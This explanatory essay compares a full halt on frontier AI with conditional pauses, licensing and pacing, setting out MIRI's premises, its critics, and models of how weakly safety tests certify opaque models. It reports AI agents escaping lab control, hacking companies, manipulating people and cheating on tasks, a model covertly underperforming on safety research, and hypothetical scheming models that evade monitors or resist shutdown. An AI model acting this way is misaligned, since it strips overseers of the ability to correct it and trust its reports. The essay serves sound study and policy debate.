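# Why alignment pessimists want a full halt to AI development instead of conditional pauses or slowdowns

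## What is a full halt, and how does it differ from a conditional pause, a licence or a slowdown?

A full halt to AI development is a proposed worldwide stop, with no fixed end date, to all work that advances the capabilities of the most powerful AI systems. Its main advocates are alignment pessimists, researchers and campaigners who think that superintelligence built with today's methods would very probably pursue aims its makers did not intend, with catastrophic results. Superintelligence here means AI that substantially exceeds humans at all cognitive tasks. Governments and companies could instead agree to a conditional pause, which would stop work only when a model shows some dangerous ability, a licensing system, which would require a regulator's approval for each large project, or a slowdown, which would reduce the pace of the work. Many pessimists think these milder measures are better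 than nothing but not enough. The debate can be hard to follow because campaigners, politicians and researchers have all used the word "pause" for different things.

### How developers train a model, and why they cannot read the result

Frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The output depends on the network's weights, billions of adjustable numbers that developers don't set by hand. Developers start with random values and feed in a passage from a huge collection of text. The network assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a formula scores how close this guess was to the actual next word. For every weight, the training software works out whether a slightly higher or lower value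 would have improved the score. It then shifts all the weights a little in the better direction and repeats the process with more passages, covering trillions of words.

After this first stage, the network can continue almost any text. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train it on tasks. The model produces an answer or a piece of code, a person or an automatic checker grades it, and the software adjusts the weights to make highly graded behaviour more likely. This second stage helps turn a text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that can work alone for hours.

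Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the whole training process, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common estimate for the first stage is six times the number of weights times the number of words in the training text, so a network with a trillion weights trained on ten trillion words needs about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Regulators like this measure because a developer can state it before training begins, whereas a model's abilities can be tested only once it exists. It is a rough proxy for ability, since better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations.

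At the end of training, the developers have a working model stored as a file of numbers. They can inspect every number, but they can't tell from them why the model gave a certain answer or how it will behave in a situation that never came up in training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that campaigns for a full halt, likens such models to black boxes in its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats*. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, argues in an endorsement on the website of the campaign group ControlAI that developers cannot currently comply with any effective regulation because "they do not understand what they ...".

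Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend. (An "aim" is the outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards across many situations; the word implies nothing about feelings.) One difficulty is choosing what to reward. Another is inner alignment, which is whether a model acquires the aims its developers trained it towards, and this can fail even when the reward is right. Suppose a program learns a video game in which it earns a reward for reaching a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. A program that seeks coins and a program that simply runs right earn identical rewards, so training doesn't favour either. They behave differently only when someone moves the coin, which a developer can do in a small game. Pessimists worry about the same ambiguity in a superintelligence, because it may already be too powerful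 to correct by the time a situation first reveals which aim it has.

### One training run under four policies

Suppose a laboratory trained its best model with 10²⁷ FLOP and now wants to train a successor with ten times as much. It has the chips, data and electricity it needs. What it may do next depends on whether the policy in force is a full halt, a conditional pause, a licence requirement or a slowdown.

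| Policy | What it stops | What triggers it | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full halt | All work that advances frontier capabilities, everywhere | No event in the laboratory; it begins when states agree | Governments, by treaty | No date; at the earliest, a solution to the alignment problem |
| Conditional pause | Training or release beyond a stated level of ability | A test or judgement that a model has crossed a capability threshold | The developer or a regulator | Safeguards stated in advance |
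| Licensing regime | Runs or releases without approval | A plan to train or release a frontier model | A regulator, case by case | Approval |
| Pacing | Progress above a set speed | No single event; the limit applies throughout | Governments, or developers acting together | A decision to loosen the limit |

Under a full halt, the laboratory could not carry out the training run, even with a good safety record and reassuring tests of its current model. Moving the project abroad would not help, because the ban is worldwide. A better algorithm that reached the same ability with the old amount of compute would not help either, because the ban also covers research that advances frontier capabilities. In most versions, the laboratory could keep offering its existing model.

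Under a conditional pause, the training run begins on schedule, and during it the laboratory carries out evaluations, or tests of what the model can do or how it tends to behave. The threshold for pausing might be the ability to do an AI researcher's job unaided. A model that stays below the threshold goes on sale. If the model crosses it, the laboratory pauses training until it has put the stated safeguards in place, perhaps tighter security against theft and closer monitoring. A model with the worrying ability may therefore already exist when the pause starts.

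Under a licensing regime, a laboratory needs a regulator's approval before it begins a training run. It submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The regulator then approves the run, refuses it or attaches conditions. How much this restrains laboratories depends almost entirely on the standard of proof. The effect could range from a de facto halt, if the regulator refuses every application, to very little change, if it approves most of them.

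Pacing lets the laboratory reach its tenfold increase, but later. If the rules allowed training compute to grow at most threefold a year, the laboratory would need a little over two years, and safety researchers could study the intermediate models in the meantime. Employees of frontier laboratories adopted the term in an open letter in July 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised them for distinguishing "pacing" from older terms such as pause, slowdown and shutdown, and for requesting preparations for a later intervention but not the intervention itself.

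Real proposals often combine these categories. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposed a "pause" on training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The limit was 10¹² weights, 10²⁵ FLOP or abilities that developers expect to exceed GPT-4's. An international agency would approve large training runs, as in a licensing system, but it could allow runs above the limit only if developers could guarantee safety. PauseAI added that alignment may prove unsolvable, in which case such training should never happen. Nobody can give that guarantee today, so for the tenfold run this "pause" would amount to a full halt.

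A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders announced in September 2026 combines a permanent ban with a conditional pause. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, says the bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The tenfold run would wait for the agency and could then go ahead under its rules if the successor fell outside the ban. It might not, because the bill defines superintelligence to include systems that match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", a far lower bar than exceeding humans at everything. A strict reading might cover the successor, or even models already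 on sale. A ban on superintelligence can therefore be narrow or nearly total, depending on its definition.

### The six-month letter and Yudkowsky's refusal

The split between pausing and halting became public in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and the letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, policymakers and developers would speed up work on new regulators, the tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm and public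 funding for safety research. The letter did not call for a pause on AI development in general. Its signatories included Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, according to The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio*, and the institute's count has since reached 31,810.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, did not sign the letter. He wrote in TIME on 29 March that a six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium" and that he respected the people who had signed, but that the letter understated the danger and was "asking for too little to solve it". He thought the signatories were focused on AI that competes with humans, when the danger lies in what happens after AI becomes smarter than humans. He also argued that nobody can calculate in advance where the critical thresholds are, so a laboratory might cross one without noticing.

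Yudkowsky also objected that six months was far too short. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the first notion of artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense of not killing everyone, could reasonably take at least half as long, or about thirty years. He also argued that researchers could not learn by trial and error as engineers normally do, since the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to try again. The thirty-year figure is a guess based on how long AI took to develop, and the article gives no calculation to support it, but his conclusion requires only that the work take much longer than six months.

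Yudkowsky and the letter's signatories had fairly similar standards. The signatories also held that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, and they asked for a pause of "at least" six months. Anyone who applied that standard and shared Yudkowsky's view of how hard the problem is would support a stop lasting decades. Yudkowsky and the signatories disagreed about whether a short, intense effort could produce trustworthy protocols. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have backed a six-month moratorium if it had come with a plan for survival, but that no such plan existed.

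He asked instead for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He considered exempting AI trained solely on biology problems, but said he would drop the idea at once if it complicated matters. Under his proposal, governments would shut down all large clusters of GPUs, the chips used to train AI, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the compute anyone could use for training and lower the cap over the years to offset improvements in algorithms. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he said, the allied states should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear war.

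That last passage drew the fiercest reaction. Two days later, Yudkowsky clarified that he meant states should be ready to hit a rogue data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to retaliate. He said he had not proposed nuclear strikes. He conceded that attacking a country for breaking an agreement it never signed would be extraordinary, and said he did not expect governments to adopt the proposal. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House press briefing.

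Yudkowsky's tone has since hardened. In 2023 he called the weaker measure an improvement on the margin. In September 2025, when he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he told the New York Times that anything short of an effective shutdown treaty would be a "sad little consolation prize" (quoted in The Decoder's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*).

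### Who wants a halt today

MIRI has the longest history of any advocate of a full halt, though its founders set it up to speed progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It turned to alignment within a few years, after Yudkowsky concluded that such a system would not share human values by default. By 2020 its leaders doubted that their own research or anyone else's would succeed in time, and in 2023 they shifted much of their effort to public communication. MIRI now calls on the world to "stop AI development altogether" until someone solves the alignment problem.

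Taken literally, that would stop work on software that reads X-rays. Elsewhere MIRI draws the line more narrowly. Its *Research* names "increasingly general AI models" as the target, and according to its *Announcing* (2026), the sample treaty its governance team published in late 2025 is meant to show that a halt on frontier development is feasible. The narrower reading is probably the one to hold MIRI to. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the governance team favours first building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, and halting at some later point.

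ControlAI campaigns to prohibit superintelligent AI, which it defines as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. This bans an outcome, and by itself does not settle whether the tenfold run could go ahead, because nobody can be certain beforehand whether the successor would qualify. Under ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, Britain would also monitor and restrict the "precursors" of superintelligence. If the next generation of frontier models counts as a precursor and the restriction is tight, the policy comes close to a full halt; otherwise the laboratory may carry on for some time. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced the bill, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law, and Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support it.

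PauseAI's current request is for a pause on advanced general-purpose AI development, with a binding international treaty as its eventual basis. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, describe the end state as a global moratorium on training the most capable systems, with verification and a standing body to enforce it. They are frank that the pause is an instrument. Their underlying goal is that nobody builds superintelligence "until or unless" people know how to control it, they would back a better lever if one appeared, and they chose this one partly because a movement needs a single clear demand. (PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders and approach.)

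The Future of Life Institute, whose earlier letter asked for a six-month pause, organised a statement in October 2025 in favour of prohibiting superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the supporters. The prohibition has no fixed end date and would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. The institute counts more than 134,000 signatories. Like ControlAI's campaign, the statement concerns superintelligence and not every advance at the frontier, so someone could sign it and still let the tenfold run proceed.

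Other people also want a pause now but, unlike these groups, expect training to resume, with stronger models, under supervision. The best-known example is the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, who told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under its recommended "Plan A", according to the unofficial *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, countries declare their computing infrastructure and the whole world suspends new training runs. After long negotiations, training restarts under a joint regime in which frontier companies publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. The essay describes the aim as "scaling slowly and safely towards superintelligence", as quoted in Axios' *First look*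 (2026).

The project also considered a complete stop, which it calls "Plan S". It expects that even a well-run stop would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so, but it considers Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". The project would prefer the stop if the international deal looked stable and training stronger models early in the deal would add little to safety, or more danger than help. It would prefer to resume training if the deal looked fragile and those models would be both safe and useful for alignment research. It thinks the best versions of Plan S would also plan for an eventual restart. The laboratory with the tenfold run would have to stop under either plan. Under Plan A, it could expect to train its model some years later, with its methods open to its rivals. MIRI would make it wait until the alignment problem was solved, however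 long that took.

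## Why does pessimism about alignment point to stopping and not to slowing down?

MIRI and the AI Futures Project both think that superintelligence could kill everyone, so the size of the danger doesn't explain why only MIRI insists on a halt with no end date. The case for such a halt depends on narrower claims about how training works, where recovery becomes impossible, what tests can establish and how fast safety research moves. Its advocates rarely set these out in one place. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, her review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, complained that they had not fully explained some of their premises. Written out as a list, the argument runs as follows:

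1. Current training methods do not reliably set a model's aims.
2. Nobody can say beforehand at what level of capability a failure becomes impossible to recover from.
3. No test on an opaque model, whose aims and reasons developers cannot read off its weights, can certify that it will be safe beyond that level.
4. Safety research on deep learning is too slow for any feasible delay to make much difference.

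The argument also assumes that a misaligned superintelligence would defeat humanity in a conflict. *The Problem*, MIRI's short statement of its case, puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Anyone who thinks humanity would win has much less reason to want a halt, whatever the state of alignment research.

### From unreliable aims to an open-ended stop

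As in the game with the coin, many different aims can produce the behaviour that training rewards. MIRI compares training to natural selection, which favoured only reproduction but gave people a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to produce similar aims, which match the developers' wishes during training and diverge from them later. It also points out that OpenAI wrote in July 2023 that its alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because they rely on people being able to supervise the system.

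Unreliable aims would not be a reason to stop if developers could always repair them later, as manufacturers do with many faulty products. MIRI thinks such repair will stop being possible because of the same quality that makes an AI agent useful. An agent that can finish a project lasting months has to keep steering towards an outcome when its plans fail. If the outcome is the wrong one, a developer who tries to retrain the agent or switch it off is another obstacle, and a capable enough agent will find a way round. This requires no survival instinct. The chess program Stockfish constantly changes its plans while keeping the same objective of winning.

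Developers need to know when an AI agent could permanently escape their control. MIRI says a "wait and see" approach is probably not survivable, because progress is fast and it is hard to predict when an agent will gain this ability. MIRI expects AI to go quickly from below human ability to above it. Within about a year, Go programs went from never having beaten the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. AI systems that do AI research could also speed up the development of their successors.

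A system with bad aims has good reason to behave well while its developers can still correct it. MIRI concludes that no amount of testing in safe settings will show whether a superintelligence is friendly, and it does not expect tools for inspecting a model's internals to show this soon either.

A slowdown might still buy time for research. But MIRI thinks alignment could easily take "multiple generations of researchers", and it doubts that a well-funded crash programme would help. Such a programme would need people able to recognise the fatal flaw in a promising proposal and willing to reject every proposal if necessary. MIRI thinks there are too few of these people, and that whoever set up the programme would struggle to distinguish them from the many people with strong incentives to believe in their own ideas.

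### What each premise rules out

Each premise counts against a different policy, and if it were false, a milder measure might be enough.

| Premise | What it rules out | What might be enough if it were false |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reliably set aims | Carrying on, with today's alignment training as the safeguard | A licence that checks whether the developer used the methods that work |
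| Nobody can locate the point of no return | A conditional pause triggered by a capability threshold | A conditional pause that begins well below the known danger point |
| No test can certify an opaque model | Licensing, and any pause that ends when a model passes its tests | A licence that requires the model to pass the test |
| Research is too slow | Pacing, and pauses of fixed length | A slowdown or pause long enough for researchers to finish |

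The laboratory in the earlier example wants to train a successor with ten times the compute. Under a conditional pause, it might pass the point of no return before anything triggered the pause. Under a licensing regime, a regulator without a valid test could refuse every application, which amounts to a halt, or approve some on evidence that has little bearing on the danger. Pacing would delay the successor by a couple of years, but the alignment problem would still be unsolved when it arrived.

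If all four premises are true, even a combination of measures ends with somebody approving a model on inadequate evidence. A combination would still do better than any single measure, because a slower pace gives regulators more time to develop tests and a licensing system gives them the power to act on the results.

The halt has no end date because of the fourth premise, that research will be slow. If the other three premises are true but research is fairly quick, the world still has to stop, but it can plan to restart in a few years. People can therefore accept most of MIRI's reasoning without accepting its conclusion. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) agrees with much of the essay and strongly supports building an "off switch" for frontier AI, but somewhat disagrees with a long halt.

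### The gap between "before" and "after"

Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, combines the claims about the point of no return and about testing by describing a gap between weaker AI and superintelligence. Before the gap, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After it, a superintelligence would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. Engineers can test their methods only before the gap, but the methods have to work the first time they are used after it.

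The book's online supplement, which a participant reproduced in the discussion of Boaz Barak's *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, explains this with a story. Suppose you are thinking of making your colleague Bob dictator of your country, and you first let him play dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. He behaves well. But the townspeople are watching him and can still throw him out, and he has no army to send against parliament, so he never faces the choice you were worried about.

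As a way around this, Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether researchers could learn to read an AI's internal state, build a simulation in which the AI believes it could take over, and safely watch what it does. According to the supplement, researchers would need a theory of the AI's mind to know whether the simulation had put it in the same state as a real opportunity would. They could not test that theory in the real situation without running the risk they were trying to avoid. The AI, or a successor it had helped to build, might also differ a good deal from the one they had studied.

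The book allows that experiments on weak systems can teach researchers something. It compares the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can barely adjust after launch. It concedes that engineers with a strong predictive theory sometimes succeed on the first try, but says that AI researchers have no comparable theory. A defence of the book, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, more bluntly compares the task to coaching a high-school pupil to secure a computer against the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency.

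Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, warns that comparisons like these can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. The book's supplement lists reasons why superintelligence could be harder to handle than nuclear weapons. Kraus replies that nuclear weapons descended from lethal explosives, whereas superintelligence would descend from comparatively harmless chat assistants. But the Bob story depends on whether good behaviour without an opportunity to misbehave predicts good behaviour with one, not on any engineering precedent, and the critics mostly dispute that prediction.

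### How much would two extra years buy?

A small model shows how much depends on the speed of research. It is an illustration with invented numbers and not a forecast. Suppose that researchers solve alignment at a constant yearly rate λ (lambda), so that they are as likely to succeed in one year as in any other. The chance that they succeed within T years is

P(T) = 1 − exp(−λT)

and the average wait is 1/λ years. Suppose also that superintelligence is two years away and that a slowdown would make it four. The middle row below uses Yudkowsky's 2023 guess of about thirty years.

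| Yearly rate λ | Chance in 2 years | Chance in 4 years | Average wait | Time needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2% | 4% | 100 years | 230 years |
| 0.033 | 6% | 12% | 30 years | 69 years |
| 0.3 | 45% | 70% | about 3 years | about 8 years |

At the lowest rate, doubling the time doubles the chance of success but still leaves a 96% chance of failure. At the highest rate, the same slowdown adds 25 percentage points, which is about the most that two extra years can add, whatever the rate. If research were much faster than that, the slowdown would add little, because researchers would probably finish in time without it. A slowdown is therefore most attractive to someone who thinks alignment is hard but only a few years from a solution.

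The model also shows why a pessimist would not set an end date for a halt. If the rate is constant, the average remaining wait for a solution stays the same however long the search has failed. With λ at 0.01 per year, it is still a hundred years after fifty years of failure. MIRI accordingly asks for delay "for as long as necessary".

Few people are sure of a single value for λ. Someone who gave equal odds to 0.01 and 0.3 would expect the two extra years to raise the chance of success from about 24% to 37%, with almost all of that gain coming from the possibility that the problem is fairly easy. That person has a good reason to support a slowdown today. But after ten years without a solution, the same person should be about 95% sure that the slower rate is the true one, and so would be close to a pessimist.

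The choice of policy may change λ. Kraus thinks that perhaps the best reason for optimism is that AI systems could speed up alignment research, and a halt would freeze the systems available for that work. In the model, ten years of supervised progress at λ = 0.05 would give the same 39% chance as a fifty-year halt at λ = 0.01. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to discover an alignment method independently would already be too dangerous to trust. Barak objects that they treat AI as either too weak to help much or too dangerous to use. Laboratories already use models for research every day, so some middle ground clearly exists, but nobody knows whether systems in that range can help with the hard part of alignment.

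Kraus also reports a bolder claim from the book's supplement, that people can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right. If this is true, it is a problem for a halt as well. Suppose that 0.01 correct solutions appear per year, along with 0.05 proposals that are wrong but equally convincing. The first proposal to be accepted would then be correct only one time in six, however long the halt had lasted. Extra decades would help only if researchers used them to get better at spotting errors.

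### Can developers find and fix errors on the way?

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) attacks the "before and after" picture most directly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They see no reason to expect a sharp line between a powerless agent and one that could take over the world. They argue that a long middle range separates the two, and that Microsoft is in it, since nobody could easily shut the company down and it could not easily conquer the world. Cars, aircraft and electricity became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and changed the next version. They expect AI systems to pass through the middle range too, and to show their faults there while people can still correct them.

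They say this is already happening. Between GPT-1 and GPT-5, OpenAI's models became far more controllable, and no single breakthrough was responsible. The company released each version, observed the problems and patched them.

They also challenge the premise that training fails to set a model's aims. Evolution could shape human motives only through the genome, which holds far less information than a brain. Training adjusts every weight in a network directly, so Barnett and colleagues think it resembles a child's upbringing more than evolution. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. This considerably weakens the analogy with sugar and fat, but being able to adjust the weights directly doesn't let a developer predict which of several aims those weights will produce in a new situation.

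Kraus also doubts that there is a sharp line. He suggests that Yudkowsky and Soares may be assuming a sudden jump in intelligence, like the one that took humans so far beyond chimpanzees. If no such jump occurs, developers could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment, gives the most detailed version of this view in the same discussion. In practice, he says, there would be a long series of Bobs. One would do an intern's work, a later one would manage a team, and eventually one might become the real mayor of a town and then run a province. He thinks it very unlikely that every Bob would hide its intentions perfectly while making mistakes at everything else, as the book's scenario requires. He expects any tendency towards covert behaviour to change gradually from one generation to the next and to become visible well before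 lives are at stake. If the outcome is bad anyway, he thinks it will be because people missed every one of many chances to prevent it.

Yudkowsky argues that a gradual path still has to cross from conditions where developers can learn from failures to conditions where failures are fatal. "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them," he writes. One participant accepts that the conditions differ but doubts that the difference matters, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Another replies that the comparison leaves out incentives, because an AI that could defeat its developers has a reason to turn on them that a weaker one mostly lacks.

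Pessimists also argue that repeated fixes may not remove scheming, because developers can correct only the scheming they detect. If developers catch a model plotting, retrain it and see no more plots, the retraining may have changed the model's aims, or the model may have learned not to think about a takeover while it has no chance of succeeding. Better monitoring will catch some of these cases, but its first full test comes when a model could take over, and nobody can repeat that test after a failure.

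Barnett and colleagues would call this reasoning unfalsifiable. They write that if a coworker brings home-made cookies to the office, the cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. They have a point, because if bad behaviour is taken as proof of bad aims and good behaviour is ignored, no observation of a weak system could reassure a pessimist. But people trust the coworker partly because they have known many others, some of whom had real opportunities to do harm, and nobody has comparable experience with AI systems that could seize power.

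When Barak asked what evidence would change his critics' minds, one of them proposed two tests. The first was for current models to come close to zero failures on safety tasks within their abilities. The second was for researchers to fully understand how GPT-2 Small, a tiny language model from 2019, works. Success on the first would shift this critic's view but probably not change it overall. Another participant warned that researchers who try to drive a failure rate to zero may mistake a falling number for real progress.

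*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) was posted on 16 September 2026, exactly a year after Yudkowsky and Soares published the book. The post says that the loss of control over AI agents stopped being hypothetical during that year. By March, they write, Anthropic had unexpectedly found nation-state-level hacking ability in its Mythos model. In May, agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI and soon reached the internet, and by July they were hacking other companies. In a similar incident at Anthropic, agents manipulated people. The post also describes swarms of agents that cooperated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources.

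These events support the premise that training does not reliably set aims. They also fit Barak's prediction better than the book's picture of an AI that bides its time, because the agents misbehaved when they had no prospect of winning and people noticed. A pessimist can answer that clumsy systems get caught and the dangerous ones will go unnoticed. The slow disclosure is a harder problem for Barak. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, OpenAI was not reasonably open about the events until the end of July, and outsiders learned in August that the events had been much worse than the first announcements implied. Learning by iteration requires someone to see a failure, report it and change course before the next model arrives, and on their account more than two months passed before the report.

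### Which premises carry the weight?

The argument for a halt depends on the claim that training does not reliably set an AI's aims, but this claim gives little reason to prefer a halt to a slowdown. Barnett and colleagues reject it, while many supporters of licensing and pacing accept it, and it is why they want regulation at all.

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about the point of no return is stronger than its critics suggest, because it doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability. If capability grows smoothly, there may be no visible line, and regulators will find it harder to put a threshold in the right place. Smooth growth helps the critics in another way, by making lessons from one generation more likely to apply to the next. Their objection therefore bears on the third premise, that no test on an opaque model can establish safety beyond the point where failure is fatal. Most of the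 case for stopping now depends on this premise, because if it is true, regulators cannot issue a licence on good grounds and nobody can say when a conditional pause should end.

The absence of an end date depends on the fourth premise, which has the least evidence behind it. MIRI's "multiple generations" is the judgement of people who have spent two decades on the problem, and Yudkowsky's thirty years was a guess. Nobody has measured λ or has a good way to measure it, and a rate inferred from a small field of human researchers may not hold once AI systems do much of the work.

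The four premises don't have to be certain. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, there would be a 41% chance that all four were. That is well below MIRI's confidence, but a 41% chance that every milder measure fails would still be a strong reason to stop. It would be a much weaker reason to rule out restarting after ten years, because a decade of research during a halt would provide the first real evidence of how fast that research can progress.

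## Could any test show that an opaque model is safe enough to continue?

Regulators deciding whether to license a model and laboratories hoping to end a pause both have to rely heavily on tests. MIRI objects that a capable model with harmful aims will also pass them if it recognises the test or has nothing to gain yet by misbehaving, so passing is weak evidence that a model has no such aims.

This certification argument relies on a general rule about evidence and does not require perfect safety. Passing a test is evidence that a model is safe only to the extent that an unsafe model would probably have failed it. Some tests meet that condition much better than others.

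### Testing what a model can do and what it would do

To test whether a model can break into a well-defended computer network, a developer can build a copy of such a network and tell the model to attack it. A successful attack shows that the model has the ability, whatever its aims are. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions or more time, or it may have "sandbagged", which means deliberately performing below its ability. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some safety research. Capability evaluations therefore give a lower bound on what a model can do, while a regulator wants an upper bound.

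Developers narrow this gap by working hard to get the best performance they can out of a model. For a while, that allowed a fairly simple safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives a system must meet to be safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. For the systems of that time, a developer could argue that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, without needing a theory of the model's aims.

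The argument that a model is too weak to do serious harm stops working as models improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, so Anthropic has to rely on safeguards against that danger. If a model could cause a disaster by itself, its developer would have to argue that the model's aims would keep it from doing so.

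To test a model's aims, developers put it in a situation where it could misbehave, perhaps by cheating on a task, and record what it does. A good result is ambiguous for the reason MIRI gives, and a bad result can be ambiguous too. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it has detected a simulation in which its actions have no consequences.

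### How strong would the evidence have to be?

Bayes' rule gives a way to put numbers on this. Start with the odds that a model is safe, and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which compares how often safe and harmful models pass the test:

odds of safety after a pass = odds of safety before × P(pass | safe) / P(pass | harmful)

Suppose a regulator puts the chance that a model hides harmful aims at 20% and will tolerate at most 0.25%. The odds of safety start at 4 to 1 and must reach 399 to 1, so the evidence must favour safety by about 100 to 1. Now suppose that safe models always pass a test, while harmful ones pass it 90% of the time because they usually recognise that they are being tested. A pass favours safety by 1/0.9, or about 1.1 to 1, which lowers the regulator's estimate from 20% to 18.4%.

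| How often a harmful model passes | Evidence from one pass | Suspicion after one pass | Independent passes needed to reach 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 to 1 | 18.4% | 44 |
| 50% | 2 to 1 | 11.1% | 7 |
| 10% | 10 to 1 | 2.4% | 2 |
| 1% | 100 to 1 | 0.25% | 1 |

Developers run far more than forty-four tests, but the last column assumes that each test gives a harmful model a fresh chance of failing, and a model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it. Suppose 85% of harmful models recognise every test and always pass, while the other 15% fail two times out of three. A harmful model picked at random still passes any single test 90% of the time, so the regulator's suspicion after one pass is 18.4%, as before. It falls only to 17.5% after a thousand passes, because the 85% never fail.

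A failure would be much more informative than a pass. It would be strong evidence that the model was harmful, though not proof, because safe models also make mistakes. The same test can therefore be useful for detecting harmful models but nearly worthless for showing that a model is safe. This matters for a conditional pause, which needs evidence of harm to begin and evidence of safety to end.

The figure of 100 to 1 depends on how risky the regulator thinks the model is before testing and how much risk the regulator will accept, and people disagree about both. The next table shows how strongly the evidence must favour safety under different assumptions.

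| Starting suspicion | To reach 5% | To reach 1% | To reach 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No evidence needed | 5 to 1 | 21 to 1 |
| 20% | 5 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
| 50% | 19 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 399 to 1 |
| 90% | 171 to 1 | 891 to 1 | 3,591 to 1 |

Someone who initially puts the risk at 5% and would accept 1% needs only modest evidence, which a few decent tests might supply. Someone who starts at 90% needs evidence about 170 times as strong to reach the same 1%. The two could agree on every test result and every step of the reasoning and still disagree about whether to issue the licence. There is no accepted way to choose the starting estimate.

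Counting clean trials has a related limit. If a model fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, a developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. For a model that handles a million tasks a day, that bound still allows nearly a thousand failures daily.

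More importantly, the bound covers only situations like those tested. If 1% of real situations differ from the tests in some way that matters, the model might fail in all of them, and the overall bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. More trials of the same kind cannot bring it below 1%. Pessimists worry most about what a model would do with a real opportunity to seize power, and nobody can test that situation 3,000 times.

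### How often do models recognise tests?

The 90% pass rate above is invented. Whether real models have a similar pass rate depends on how often they recognise tests and how they behave when they do. Researchers have measured recognition much better than its effect on behaviour.

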